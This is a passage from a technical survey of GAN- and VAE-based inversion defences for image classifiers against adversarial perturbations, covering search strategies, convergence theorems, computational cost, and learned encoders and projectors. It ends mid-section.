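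The 98% for plain descent is well above the 64% to 70% that Defense-GAN achieved on clean digits from one start of 100 steps. This fits the idea that many of Defense-GAN's failures occurred because the descent stopped too early. The comparison is loose, though, because the generators and images differ, and a target that the generator itself produced is the easiest case. *Correction by Projection* (2018) draws the same distinction between generated images, for which the search inverts a calculation that took place, and real photographs, for which it can only look for the nearest match.

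Lipton and Tripathi recovered a code 1,000 times for the same unseen image, which the generator had not produced. With stochastic clipping, the average distance between the recovered codes was 0.00005, compared with 0.08 between random codes, so nearly all the runs must have ended in the same place. The result is repeatable, but 1,000 runs can all lead to an image that is not the nearest one, and a test on one image is weak evidence about the hard cases in the previous section.

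Noise did not affect the method much either. In *Correction by Projection*, stochastic clipping reconstructed noisy generated faces with a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.4 decibels, compared with 33.0 for ordinary clipping and 32.4 for no clipping. The one-decibel gain over no clipping corresponds to about 21% less squared error. However, the noise was Gaussian, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of an adversarial perturbation.

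Stochastic clipping also depends on the latent codes having a boundary. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that the near-perfect recovery applies to uniformly distributed codes. Defense-GAN assumes Gaussian codes, which have no largest permitted value. Some generators also take a label as input, and *Towards Recovery of Conditional Vectors from Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that the boundary argument does not always hold for the label.

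The same paper found that the images generated from two codes can become indistinguishable long before the codes become almost identical. A defence needs only the image, so it would normally require far fewer than 100,000 updates. Lipton and Tripathi show reconstructions that are indistinguishable from the originals after 20,000.

### Choosing a start by scoring many codes

Defense-GAN runs a full descent from every random code, even the unpromising ones. Analysis by Synthesis, which uses a separate VAE for each class, does most of its searching before the descent. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, scored 8,000 random codes for each class, kept the best one and ran 50 steps of Adam from it. For ten classes, that is 80,000 scored codes but only 500 gradient steps, a quarter of Defense-GAN's 2,000. Scoring a code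 requires no gradient, and since the codes need not depend on the input, a program could generate their images once and reuse them for every input image.

The parabola example shows why this can work. The lowest point in the worse valley has a squared distance of 2.27. Any code between about 0.78 and 1.60 starts with a smaller distance, and a standard normal draw falls in this interval 16% of the time. Small-step descent from such a code can only reduce the distance, so it cannot end in the worse valley. Among 8,000 draws, at least one code this good is practically certain to turn up. If only one code in a thousand led to the best valley, 8,000 draws would miss it about 0.03% of the time, while ten restarts would miss it 99% of the time. The remaining risk is that a code in another valley has the smallest starting distance and is chosen for the single descent.

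The method relies on very short codes. Schott and colleagues' VAEs use 8 numbers, a size they chose while tuning the model to reach 99% accuracy. Trying every combination of three values per number takes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ codes, so 8,000 random codes cover the space fairly well. Invert-and-Classify's digit generator uses codes of 20 numbers, and the same coverage would take about 3.5 billion codes. Its face generator uses 128 numbers, too many for random codes to give comparable coverage.

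Schott and colleagues say they generally get a very tight estimate of the lowest point, which they attribute to the smooth, low-dimensional search space and the scoring step. They could not check this against the true minimum, but they repeated the search with different random seeds when calculating how large a Euclidean perturbation the model could provably withstand. The average was 0.690, with a spread of only 0.005 over ten runs. This repeatability is encouraging, but a search that made the same mistake each time would also give consistent results.

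A mistake here would affect the calculation itself. Leave aside the penalty on the length of the code, and let the nearest image from the correct class lie at a distance $d_y$ from the input and the nearest from any other class at $d_c$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change each distance by at most $\varepsilon$, so the label is safe as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}.$$

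If the search misses the nearest image from the other class, the resulting $d_c$ is too large, and the model appears more robust than it is. A poor search mainly lowers accuracy in Defense-GAN, but in a class-by-class search it can also undermine the guarantee.

Running one search per class takes more computation as the number of classes grows. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) replaces the separate VAE for each class with one generator that takes the class as an input. The search still has to compare the classes, and the method returns the one that yields the closest image. Harder images may be the larger obstacle, since Analysis by Synthesis reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues.

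### Estimating the corruption during the search

Early stopping tries to finish before the generator reproduces the perturbation. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *MimicGAN*, changed the objective so that the generator would have less reason to reproduce it at all. They placed a small, untrained network $f_\theta$ after the generator to imitate whatever had happened to the images, and searched for its weights $\theta$ and the latent codes together:

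$$\min_{\theta,\,z_1,\ldots,z_N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} \|x_j - f_\theta(G(z_j))\|_1.$$

The norm is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The full objective also has a small term that rewards images the GAN's discriminator rates as real. The program alternates between updating the small network with the codes fixed and updating the codes with the network fixed. At the end, it discards $f_\theta$ and gives $G(z_j)$ to the classifier. If all the inputs have been rotated, for example, the small network can learn the rotation, and the codes can then generate upright images.

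Anirudh and colleagues found that convergence varied a lot with the random starting point, so they began every search from the average of 1,000 random codes, which is close to zero for the generators they used. They reported that this was faster and more stable. It always works in the parabola example, because from $z=0$ the slope points towards the arm on the input's side of the axis, which contains the nearest image. This depends on the example's symmetry, so it isn't guaranteed for a real generator.

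The method needs several images that share a corruption. With one image, it cannot separate the features of the image from those of the corruption. In a test with rotated faces, 8 to 10 images typically worked as well as about 100. Adversarial perturbations fit this requirement poorly, because an attacker computes a different one for each image. Anirudh and colleagues suggest that the small network learns an average of them.

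MimicGAN was tested on 500 Fashion-MNIST images, in batches of 100, with a classifier that scored 91.5% on clean images. Against five attacks that targeted only the classifier, it beat Defense-GAN by between 1.7 points (67.6% versus 65.9% for FGSM) and 5.8 points (75.7% versus 69.9% for PGD). The spread over three generators was mostly between 2 and 4 points, so the advantage on FGSM is doubtful, although MimicGAN scored higher against all five attacks. Adding only a discriminator term to Defense-GAN's objective, as an earlier defence called Cowboy did, gave slightly worse results than Defense-GAN. MimicGAN's improvement therefore probably comes from its small network or its averaged start, but the experiment did not test these separately.

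When the attack also took the generator into account, MimicGAN's accuracy was 31.1%, compared with 27.3% for Defense-GAN and 26.9% with no defence. The batches were also favorable to the method because all 100 images had undergone the same kind of attack. A deployed classifier might receive one attacked image among many clean ones, which would make the average corruption close to zero. Anirudh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the small network might break it easily.

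### Setting L without knowing the attack

On MNIST, the best $R$ is the largest number of starts that the available computing time allows, at least up to 20. Using more than 20 might eventually cause harm, since additional starts also make the generated image match the attacked input more closely, but the sweep shows no sign of this.

Choosing $L$ is harder. A defender who tuned it on clean digits would pick 1,600 steps, the most tested, and lose 2.5 points under the FGSM attack compared with 400. On Fashion-MNIST, the best value under the same attack was 800 for the classifier trained on reconstructions. Lin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Defense-GAN, wrote that both the number of steps and the learning rate need careful tuning for each dataset and generator. Going beyond the recommended 200 steps and 10 starts may make little difference on Fashion-MNIST, where *Defense-VAE* (2018)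 reports that doubling the steps, the starts or both generally improved accuracy only slightly.

The effect of more steps also depends on the size of the perturbation. At a budget of 0.1, the attack added almost no errors on digits, so the search itself caused nearly all the errors that remained after 400 steps, and a longer descent would probably have reduced them. At a budget of 0.3, the same increase in steps made the results worse.

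Samangouei and colleagues also had a reason to prefer long descents, since a white-box attacker needs more computation to differentiate through each extra step of the search. As evidence, they reported that one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM at 200 steps but only 94.7% at 25. That drop could come entirely from bad reconstructions, however, because 25 steps also reconstruct clean images poorly. Model F got 7.3% of clean digits wrong at that setting.

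Samangouei and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the number of steps, $L$, and the number of starting points, $R$, may be hard to tune without knowing the attack. A defender can estimate how many steps clean images need, but not how soon the descent will reproduce an unknown perturbation. That depends on how easily the generator can imitate the perturbation, and an attacker who knows the generator can choose one that the descent reproduces within its first few dozen steps.

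## When gradient descent is guaranteed to find the nearest image

The step and restart counts in the previous section came from trial and error on small images. A theorem could give a defender a firmer basis for choosing these counts. For example, if it proved that every descent on a certain kind of generator ends at the nearest image, one start would be enough. Several such theorems exist, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the generator's weights and the input.

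Most of them concern a simple generator. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W_i$ and then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. With $d$ layers,

$$G(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_d \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z))).$$

Inverting the generator means finding a code that produces a given image.

### One layer is easy, several can be hard

If the generator has a single ReLU layer and the image $x$ really came from it, a code $z$ that produces $x$ can be found without gradient descent, as Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) show in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*. Each positive pixel gives an equation, $w_i \cdot z = x_i$, where $w_i$ is that pixel's row of weights. Each zero pixel gives an inequality, $w_i \cdot z \le 0$, because ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative or zero. Finding a code that satisfies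 all of these is a linear program, which fast exact algorithms can solve.

A second layer already spoils this. Lei and colleagues give an example with a code of two numbers, $(a,b)$:

$$G(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a+2b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3a+b)\big).$$

The codes $(-1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both produce 1, but the code halfway between them, $(0,2)$, produces 2. The correct codes no longer form a convex set, so a linear program cannot describe them.

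Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether any code produces a given image is NP-complete for four-layer networks. A fast method that worked for every such network would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each number in the code stands for a statement, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The network has a hidden unit for each clause that outputs 1 only if all three conditions fail. The last layer adds these units up, so an output of zero means the code solves the puzzle. The remaining layers and a second output force the code's numbers to be 1 or −1. Finding the nearest image is at least as hard, because its distance from the given image is zero exactly when some code produces that image.

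This is a worst-case result about networks that output only two numbers and whose weights are built to encode puzzles. Real generators output many more numbers than they take in, but width alone does not remove the difficulty, because copying every unit of the puzzle network a hundred times would not make the puzzle easier. If inversion is easy in practice, the weights must be part of the reason.

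### Generators with random weights

Hand and Voroninski (2018), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, assume that every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian and that the generator is expansive, meaning that each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. If $n_i$ is the width of layer $i$, their condition is

$$n_i \ge c\, n_{i-1} \log n_{i-1}.$$

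With $c=1$, a code of 20 numbers needs layers of at least 60, 246 and 1,354 units. The theorem does not give a value for $c$, which may be much larger than 1.

For an image that came from such a generator, with high probability the error has a downhill direction at every code outside two small neighbourhoods. One surrounds the true code $z^*$, and the other surrounds $-\rho z^*$, where $\rho$ is positive and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. (The error has a local maximum at $z=0$, so a descent moves away from it.) The second neighbourhood exists because ReLU never outputs negative numbers, so even opposite codes produce images that overlap somewhat. A descent that starts on the wrong side can move towards the point on that side where the overlap reduces the error most.

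Hand and Voroninski describe the shape of the error but do not prove that any particular algorithm reaches the minimum. Huang, Hand and colleagues (2018) proved this for a form of gradient descent in *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors*. Before each step, their method compares the errors at $z$ and $-z$ and continues from whichever has the lower error, which keeps it out of the wrong neighbourhood. They proved that the method gets close to the true code, and that the distance to the true image then shrinks at a steady rate until it is at most a fixed multiple of the noise. Without noise, the distance shrinks to zero.

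The proof's conditions are extreme. For a network with $d$ layers, the weights must match an ideal distribution to within a constant divided by $d^{90}$, and the noise, relative to the size of the clean image, can be at most about a constant divided by $d^{42}$. With two layers, $d^{90}$ is about $10^{27}$ and $d^{42}$ is about 4.4 trillion. By comparison, a digit with 100 pixels of full ink has a Euclidean length of 10, and an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can add a change of length 8.4, or 84% of the image's length. Huang and colleagues' simulations, on two-layer networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, also recovered images to within the noise, so the real requirements are presumably far milder than the proof's.

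Later work relaxed the requirements on layer width. Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis (2020) showed in *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* that each layer need only be wider than the one before by a constant factor, without the earlier logarithmic factor. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) allows some layers to be narrower than the one before. This brings the theory closer to real designs. Defense-GAN's digit generator, for example, widens to 4,096 numbers before narrowing to 784 pixels.

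All of these results still require random weights. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption partly because the weights of some trained networks have Gaussian-like statistics. But a histogram of individual weights can look Gaussian even when the weights depend heavily on one another, and training creates such dependencies.

### Working backwards one layer at a time

Lei and colleagues instead invert deep generators one layer at a time. They recover the last hidden layer from the image, then the layer before it, and so on back to the code. Each step needs a unique solution, or the next step may start from the wrong values. In a random layer, about half the units are positive, and each positive unit gives one equation. A layer of 100 units fed by 20 therefore gives about 50 equations for 20 unknowns. The proof works if each layer has at least 2.1 times as many units as the layer feeding it.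 With noise, the bound on the error grows by a constant factor at every layer.

The layer-wise method and gradient descent both always succeeded with short codes on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. Gradient descent failed completely once the code reached 60 numbers, whereas the layer-wise method kept succeeding until 109. On a small GAN trained on MNIST, with layers of 20, 60 and 784, gradient descent missed the best code in almost every case, even with up to 10,000 steps, while the layer-wise method usually found it. The examples had Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.3 per pixel. That noise has a typical length of about 15, almost twice the attacker's 8.4, but it has no preferred direction.

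Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, removed the assumption of random weights. Many hidden units are zero for any given image, so at each stage they look for a hidden layer with few active units that could have produced the layer after it. Roughly, this hidden layer is unique if the number of active units at least doubles from one layer to the next. Stronger conditions on the weights guarantee that one of their algorithms finds it.

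The exact conditions apply to any weights, but they are hard to check because they involve the smallest set of linearly dependent columns in a weight matrix, which is NP-hard to compute. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves a related result, that even deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is intractable in general. The paper's algorithm takes time at most proportional to $(k+1)^k$ for $k$ input dimensions, ignoring a polynomial factor. This bound is 43 million for 8 dimensions and about $3 \times 10^{26}$ for 20.

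Aberdam and colleagues' experiments on random two-layer networks show where each approach works. They inverted 512 images of 625 pixels, with codes of 100 or 200 numbers and between 50 and 1,000 hidden units:

- If fewer hidden units were active than the code had numbers, every method failed, because many codes fit equally well.
- With more active units than that, but fewer than the image had pixels, the layer-wise methods recovered the code perfectly. Gradient descent also succeeded in part of this range.
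- When the hidden layer was much larger than the image, the layer-wise methods failed and gradient descent succeeded. Recovering the hidden layer alone then means solving for more unknowns than there are pixels, whereas gradient descent only ever searches over the code.

Aberdam and colleagues argue that Lei and colleagues were imprecise in blaming gradient descent's failures on long codes, because success depends on the ratio between layer sizes. This explains why the layer-wise method stopped working at 109 numbers for 250 hidden units, a ratio close to two. It doesn't explain why gradient descent had already failed at 60 numbers, where the ratio was above four and the right code should still have been unique, so those failures seem to come from the descent itself.

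They also trained a GAN on MNIST with layers of 20, 128, 392 and 784 units. Their layer-wise method did almost as well as one given the set of active units in advance, while gradient descent failed badly on many of the 512 clean images. The layer-wise method took about 75 seconds for the whole set, and gradient descent took about 30. Gradient descent could therefore have run from two starting points in the time the layer-wise method took. Judging by Defense-GAN's measurements, the second starting point would have helped considerably.

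Neither group tested adversarial images, and both used small, fully connected generators. A typical convolutional generator has hidden layers larger than its image, a condition under which the layer-wise methods failed. Gradient descent can also work well on trained generators that no theorem covers, as Lipton and Tripathi showed with 98% recovery from single starts.

### A local error bound instead of random weights

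Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) applied this kind of theory directly to attacked images in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*. Instead of random weights, they assume a local error bound. If $f$ is the squared distance and $z_t$ the code after $t$ steps, there must be some $\mu>0$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(z_t)\|_2 \ge \mu\,\|z_t - z^*\|_2$$

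at every step of the descent. The slope can then vanish only at the right code. With a smooth activation function, a suitable step size and a large enough $\mu$, they prove linear convergence, which means that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining squared error.

The theorem also requires an exact match, and the parabola example shows how much depends on this. Let the clean image be $G(1.257)=(1.257,\,1.580)$, which lies on the curve. The slope of the squared distance works out as

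$$2(z-1.257)(2z^2+2.514z+1).$$

The last factor never falls below 0.21, so the bound holds everywhere with $\mu=0.42$, and gradient descent with small enough steps always reaches the right code. Suppose an attacker then moves the image to $(0.2,\,2)$, the input used earlier. The nearest point on the curve is still the clean image, but gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find it, because the error now has a second local minimum, where 47% of random starts end.

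Thaker and colleagues handle attacks by including them in the model. They write the input as $G(z)+Dc$, where the columns of $D$ are perturbations computed on training images and $c$ sets how much of each to use, and then update $z$ and $c$ in turn. The sum, rather than $G(z)$ alone, now has to match the input exactly. With 200 training images for each of ten classes and three kinds of attack, $D$ has 6,000 columns for MNIST's 784 pixels, so $Dc$ could probably reproduce almost any input without $G(z)$. A penalty on $c$ discourages this, but with the penalty the theorem only guarantees reaching the lowest value of the objective, which need not occur at the clean image.

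The paper conjectures that the local error bound holds in practice, citing the success of GAN inversion and a proof that the bound holds when weights are near-random. It reports measurements of $\mu$ only for one-layer networks, some with deliberately non-random weights. One of these turned a code of 2 numbers into 100 outputs, and its weight rows pointed in only two directions. Its average $\mu$ was 0.013, and slightly scattering the rows raised this to 2.17. The networks used leaky ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so fails the theorem's smoothness condition.

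The experiments on real data also began with the part of the search that the theorem does not cover. For digits, the method started from the best result of ten Defense-GAN descents of 100 steps each. It then classified 75.3% of MNIST images correctly under PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3, compared with 0.03% for the undefended classifier and 90.3% for one adversarially trained against that type of attack. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it classified 76% correctly at a budget of 0.03. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so these figures are little evidence of how well the method would withstand an attacker who knows about the search.

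### Trained weights, real images and chosen noise

A real defense differs from the ideal case in three ways: the generator has trained weights, a real photograph lies some distance from the generator's range, and an attacker chooses the perturbation. Theorems that allow any noise up to a given size cover the last two together, because both add to the gap between the input and a generated image.

*Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, by Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), proves that when the noise is random and Gaussian, a gradient search reduces its squared length to a fraction of order $k/n$, for a code of $k$ numbers and an image of $n$ pixels. The earlier calculation for a flat range gave the same fraction, apart from the constant. Trained generators achieved similar reductions in the paper's experiments. As before, this reduction does not hold for an attacker who aims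 along the range.

There is one guarantee that survives all three departures, at the price of assuming that the search succeeds. It goes back to work by Ashish Bora and colleagues in 2017, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, still presents as the basic theorem for trained generators. When every pixel is visible, the triangle inequality is enough to prove a version of it. If a real image lies at distance $r$ from the range and the attacker adds a change of length $\varepsilon$, the exact projection of the attacked image is at most

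$$r + 2\varepsilon$$

from the original. At $\varepsilon=8.4$ this is at least 16.8. Two digits with 100 fully inked pixels each and no ink in common are only 14.1 apart, so at that budget the bound does not rule out any label.

| Result | Trained weights | Real image outside the range | Perturbation chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and Voroninski | no | no | no |
| Huang and colleagues | no | only if the gap is tiny | only if it is tiny |
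| Heckel and colleagues | in experiments only | no | no |
| Lei and colleagues, layer-wise | in experiments only | if the gap is small | if it is small |
| Aberdam and colleagues, layer-wise | if the sparsity conditions hold | yes, with a larger error | yes, with a larger error |
| Thaker and colleagues | if the local error bound holds | no | only if $D$ can reproduce it |
| Bora and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, but assumes a perfect search |

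Recent theory still does not guarantee that the search converges for trained GANs. *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* (2025) notes that existing results for GANs and VAEs mostly concern how well the generator's range covers the data and how many measurements recovery needs, not whether a search converges. Other work replaces gradient descent over latent codes with a network trained to do the projection. *Stochastic Orthogonal Regularization for deep projective priors* (2025) finds "little guarantee" that ordinary training gives such a network the properties that fast convergence requires, and changes the training to encourage them. *From sparse recovery to plug-and-play priors* (Joundi, Traonmilin and Aujol, 2025) extends the convergence results to slightly inaccurate projections, which any learned projection will be.

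## What the search costs and how it has been made cheaper

None of these theorems gives the number of steps a trained generator needs. In practice, defenders use numbers found by experiment, usually 200 steps from each of ten starting points, and repeat the search for every image the classifier receives.

### Counting the passes

Each step runs the generator forwards once and backwards once, and one more forward pass at the end of each descent gives its final error. Let $f_G$ and $b_G$ be the costs of a forward and a backward pass through the generator, and $f_C$ the cost of a forward pass through the classifier. Classifying one image then costs

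$$R\,\big(L\,(f_G+b_G)+f_G\big)+f_C,$$

whereas the undefended classifier costs only $f_C$. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, but half of that goes into gradients for the weights, which the search does not need. So $b_G$ is about equal to $f_G$, and 200 steps from ten starts take about as much arithmetic as 4,010 forward passes. If the generator and the classifier are of similar size, the defence makes each classification roughly 4,000 times as expensive. A larger generator raises $f_G$ and nearly the whole bill with it, which matters most for the diffusion models of later years.

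### The wait for one image and the time for many

The formula treats steps and starts alike, since doubling either doubles the arithmetic. A clock may not. Steps have to run in order, but a graphics processor (GPU) can advance all $R$ descents together by handling their codes as one batch. If a step on a batch of $B$ codes takes time $t(B)$, a single image waits for about

$$L \cdot t(R).$$

With a small generator, $t(B)$ hardly changes as $B$ starts to grow, because one code uses only a fraction of the GPU. Once the batch fills the GPU, $t(B)$ grows in proportion to $B$.

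Samangouei and colleagues timed the search for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images on one TITAN X GPU:

| Starts, $R$ | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 s | 0.543 s |
| 2 | 0.131 s | 0.510 s |
| 5 | 0.136 s | 0.535 s |
| 10 | 0.170 s | 0.675 s |
| 20 | 0.209 s | 0.825 s |

The figure of 200 steps is inferred from the times, which are almost exactly four times those for 50 steps. Four times as many steps take four times as long, but five starts take no longer than one, ten take 24% longer and twenty take 52% longer, evidently because the GPU had capacity to spare. Samangouei and colleagues considered such times acceptable for most applications. Ten starts allow about one and a half searches per second, far too slow for video at 30 frames per second.

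The timings are another reason to prefer many short descents. Twenty starts of 100 steps did better on attacked digits than ten starts of 200, and they should also finish sooner, in about 0.41 seconds instead of 0.675.

*Defense-VAE*, by Xiang Li and Shihao Ji, gives a very different picture of restarts. Li and Ji timed the Defense-GAN search on 1,000 attacked Fashion-MNIST images, using a Titan Xp GPU:

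| Steps, $L$ | Starts, $R$ | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 441.81 s |
| 400 | 10 | 875.48 s |
| 200 | 20 | 876.10 s |
| 400 | 20 | 1,720.13 s |

Here doubling the starts took as much extra time as doubling the steps, probably because with 1,000 images waiting, a program can fill the GPU with codes from different images, and each extra start then takes the place of another image's code. The first row works out at 0.22 milliseconds per step for each code, whereas a single code on the TITAN X took 2.7 milliseconds per step. The Titan Xp is a newer card but nowhere near twelve times as fast, so Li and Ji's program was probably working on many codes at once. This assumes that Samangouei and colleagues timed single images, which their paper leaves unclear. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) found that in a different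 kind of image reconstruction, processing 50 images in one batch also took less time than 50 separate runs.

The time that restarts add therefore depends on the use. They add almost none for a door camera that checks one face at a time, but a website with a queue of uploads has to spend the full computing time on each restart.

The following times are calculated from Li and Ji's rate of 0.44 seconds per image, not measured. Reconstructing Defense-GAN's 50,000 training images once would take about six hours, and reconstructing them again for each of ten passes through the data would take about two and a half days. A search attributed to Athalye and colleagues, with 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts, is 200 times the default work. It would take about 88 seconds per image, or ten days for the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

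The slow search also limits how well anyone can test the defence. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) compares a VAE-based detector with Defense-GAN on only 1,000 of 10,000 test images, because the search took 2.8 seconds per image even with 100 steps and ten starts, half the default amount of computation.

### An encoder in place of the search

The most direct way to reduce computation is to train a network to predict the code. Defense-VAE encodes the image into a code, decodes the code into a new image, and classifies the new image. This takes one forward pass through each network and no gradients.

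An ordinary VAE learns to reproduce its input, so it might also reproduce the perturbation in an adversarial image. Li and Ji therefore trained Defense-VAE on pairs, with the attacked image as the input and the clean original as the target. They made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using four settings each of FGSM, a randomised form of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Defenders can also retrain the classifier on the decoder's output, or train all the networks together.

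The encoder and decoder processed the 1,000 images in 9.03 seconds, 49 times as fast as the default search. Two other papers timed one-pass VAE defences against Defense-GAN. *PuVAE* (2019) reports 0.114 seconds against 14.8 for a batch of 128 MNIST images. Per image, the three comparisons come to:

| Comparison | Defense-GAN search | One-pass network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense-VAE* | 0.44 s | 0.009 s | 49 |
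| *PuVAE* | 0.12 s | 0.0009 s | 130 |
| *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* | 2.8 s | 0.17 s | 16 |

The search times differ by a factor of 24 and the network times by nearly 200, so the ratios reflect hardware, batching and programming as much as the methods. Counting passes suggests a larger gain than any of these ratios. Two forward passes replace about 4,010, which would reduce computation by a factor of roughly 2,000 for networks of similar size. In Li and Ji's comparison, the one-pass network took as long per image as 41 steps of the search on one code, but most of the network's time was presumably overhead, such as loading images.

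When time is short, a faster defense can also be more accurate. With a limit of one second, Defense-GAN reached between 69% and 74% accuracy in four tests, while PuVAE reached between 81% and 92%. If the limit applied to batches of the same size as in the timings, Defense-GAN's search had time for only about 7% of its usual work.

Defense-VAE also looked more accurate without a time limit. Under black-box FGSM on Fashion-MNIST with a max-norm budget of 0.3, it averaged 76.8%, compared with an average of 49.1% in the published Defense-GAN figures. The comparison favours Defense-VAE because its encoder had trained on FGSM images at the same budget. Li and Ji tested how much this mattered by leaving one attack out of the training. Leaving out either form of FGSM made little difference. Leaving out the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced average accuracy against it on Fashion-MNIST from 84% to 38%,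 but adding DeepFool, an attack that produces similar perturbations, brought it back to 82%. Defense-GAN's search needs no examples of attacks, so the encoder is faster but somewhat less general.

On CIFAR-10, Defense-VAE's lead over Defense-GAN depended on the classifier. In the white-box tests, with the classifiers left unchanged, Defense-VAE averaged 44.3% accuracy and Defense-GAN 41.0%. But on two of the three classifiers, Defense-VAE scored lower than Defense-GAN in all six tests, for example 44.9% against 51.9% under FGSM. Both of those scores are too low to be much use in practice, since the same classifier scored 86.5% on clean images.

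### An encoder that supplies the starting code

*Invert and Defend* replaces the random starts with an encoder's estimate of the code, then improves that estimate with $T$ steps of gradient descent. Lin and colleagues call the method InvGAN.

Lin and colleagues trained the encoder without any real images. They draw a random code $z$, generate the image $G(z)$ and train the encoder to recover $z$ from it, so the correct code is always known. Real photographs come without known codes, and the generator cannot produce many of them exactly. Lin and colleagues argue that training the encoder to match them anyway gives blurry reconstructions. Their loss has one term for the error in the code and another for the error in the image. The image term stops decreasing once the image error is below a threshold. A third term, from a discriminator, favours reconstructions that resemble the generator's output.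 Because the training needs only the generator, it would also work where the owner of private images has published a generator but not the images.

The paper includes a theorem that an encoder that inverts its training codes well will, with high probability, also invert new ones. The printed proof does not establish this, so the case for the encoder depends on the experiments. One of the proof's inequalities implies that two random codes of 128 numbers have at least a 99.9% chance of being arbitrarily close together, but such codes are typically about 16 apart.

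Because timings depend so much on the implementation, Lin and colleagues measured computation as the number of starts times the number of steps. On clean Fashion-MNIST images, InvGAN reached a higher accuracy than Defense-GAN with far fewer total steps. The improvement was largest on CIFAR-10, where the defended classifier scored 66% on clean images with InvGAN and 44% with Defense-GAN. The undefended classifier scored 95%, so even with InvGAN's better starting point, the defence lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points.

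The tests of InvGAN under attack used $T=1{,}000$ steps, half the total in Defense-GAN's default of ten descents of 200 steps each. The saving comes entirely from removing the restarts, which can run in parallel. Based on the TITAN X timings, 1,000 steps from a single code would take about 2.7 seconds, while ten parallel descents of 200 steps would take 0.675 seconds. This version of InvGAN could therefore take four times as long as Defense-GAN to process a single image.

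In the earlier reconstruction test on CIFAR-10, running 200 steps of descent after the encoder's guess did not raise accuracy. Lin and colleagues keep the steps because they "offer security against common end-to-end attacks", which target the encoder, generator and classifier together. The descent is therefore meant more to make attacks harder than to improve the image, and it is worth the extra computation only if it does make them harder.

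### Learned projectors from compressed sensing

Searching a generator's latent space also takes a lot of computation in compressed sensing, the problem of recovering an image from far fewer measurements than it has pixels. One method, by Viraj Shah and Chinmay Hegde, alternates between adjusting the image to fit the measurements and projecting it onto the generator's range. Each projection is a 100-step search from a random code, and the method needs many projections per image.

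Raj, Li and Bresler (2019), in *GAN-based Projector for Faster Recovery with Convergence Guarantees in Linear Inverse Problems*, trained a network to do the projection. They call it $G^\dagger$, and it maps an image to a code, so that $G(G^\dagger(x))$ is the projected image. The generator stays fixed while training minimises

$$\|G(G^\dagger(G(z)+\nu))-G(z)\|^2+\lambda\,\|G^\dagger(G(z)+\nu)-z\|^2$$

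on average over random codes $z$ and random noise $\nu$. The noise moves the training images off the range, so that the network learns to bring them back. Its size took some tuning. With weak noise the network could project only images that were already close to the range, and with strong noise it altered images that were already in it.

With the learned projector, recovering a CelebA face took between 0.09 and 0.14 seconds, depending on the number of measurements. Shah and Hegde's method took 60 seconds or more. Bora and colleagues' method, which searches directly for a code that fits the measurements, took between 5.8 and 11.2 seconds with two starts, or 64 to 80 times as long as the learned projector. Raj and colleagues also found the projector more accurate than Bora and colleagues' method.

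Defending a classifier would be the simplest case of their method. Every pixel is visible, so the input image itself is the best fit to the measurements, and recovery takes a single pass through $G^\dagger$ and then $G$. Defense-VAE works the same way, except that it trains with attacks rather than random noise. The speed-up of 64 to 80 times was measured on a harder problem and does not apply directly to this one.

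The theory behind the method shows what a defender would still need. Raj and colleagues call a projector $\delta$-approximate if, for every image $x$,

$$\|x-G(G^\dagger(x))\|^2 \le \min_z\|x-G(z)\|^2+\delta.$$

They prove that the error of the recovered image is then at most proportional to $\delta$, if the measurements preserve distances between generated images well enough. But they have no bound on $\delta$ for a trained network and leave that to future work. Training reduces the average error over random noise, but $\delta$ has to cover the worst image, which an attacker would look for.

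### The encoder as a target

An encoder is a neural network like any other and can be fooled like any other. The linear model that Goodfellow and his co-authors used for classifiers gives a sense of how easily. Suppose each number in the code is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average magnitude 0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.3 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by

$$0.3 \times 0.01 \times 784 \approx 2.35.$$

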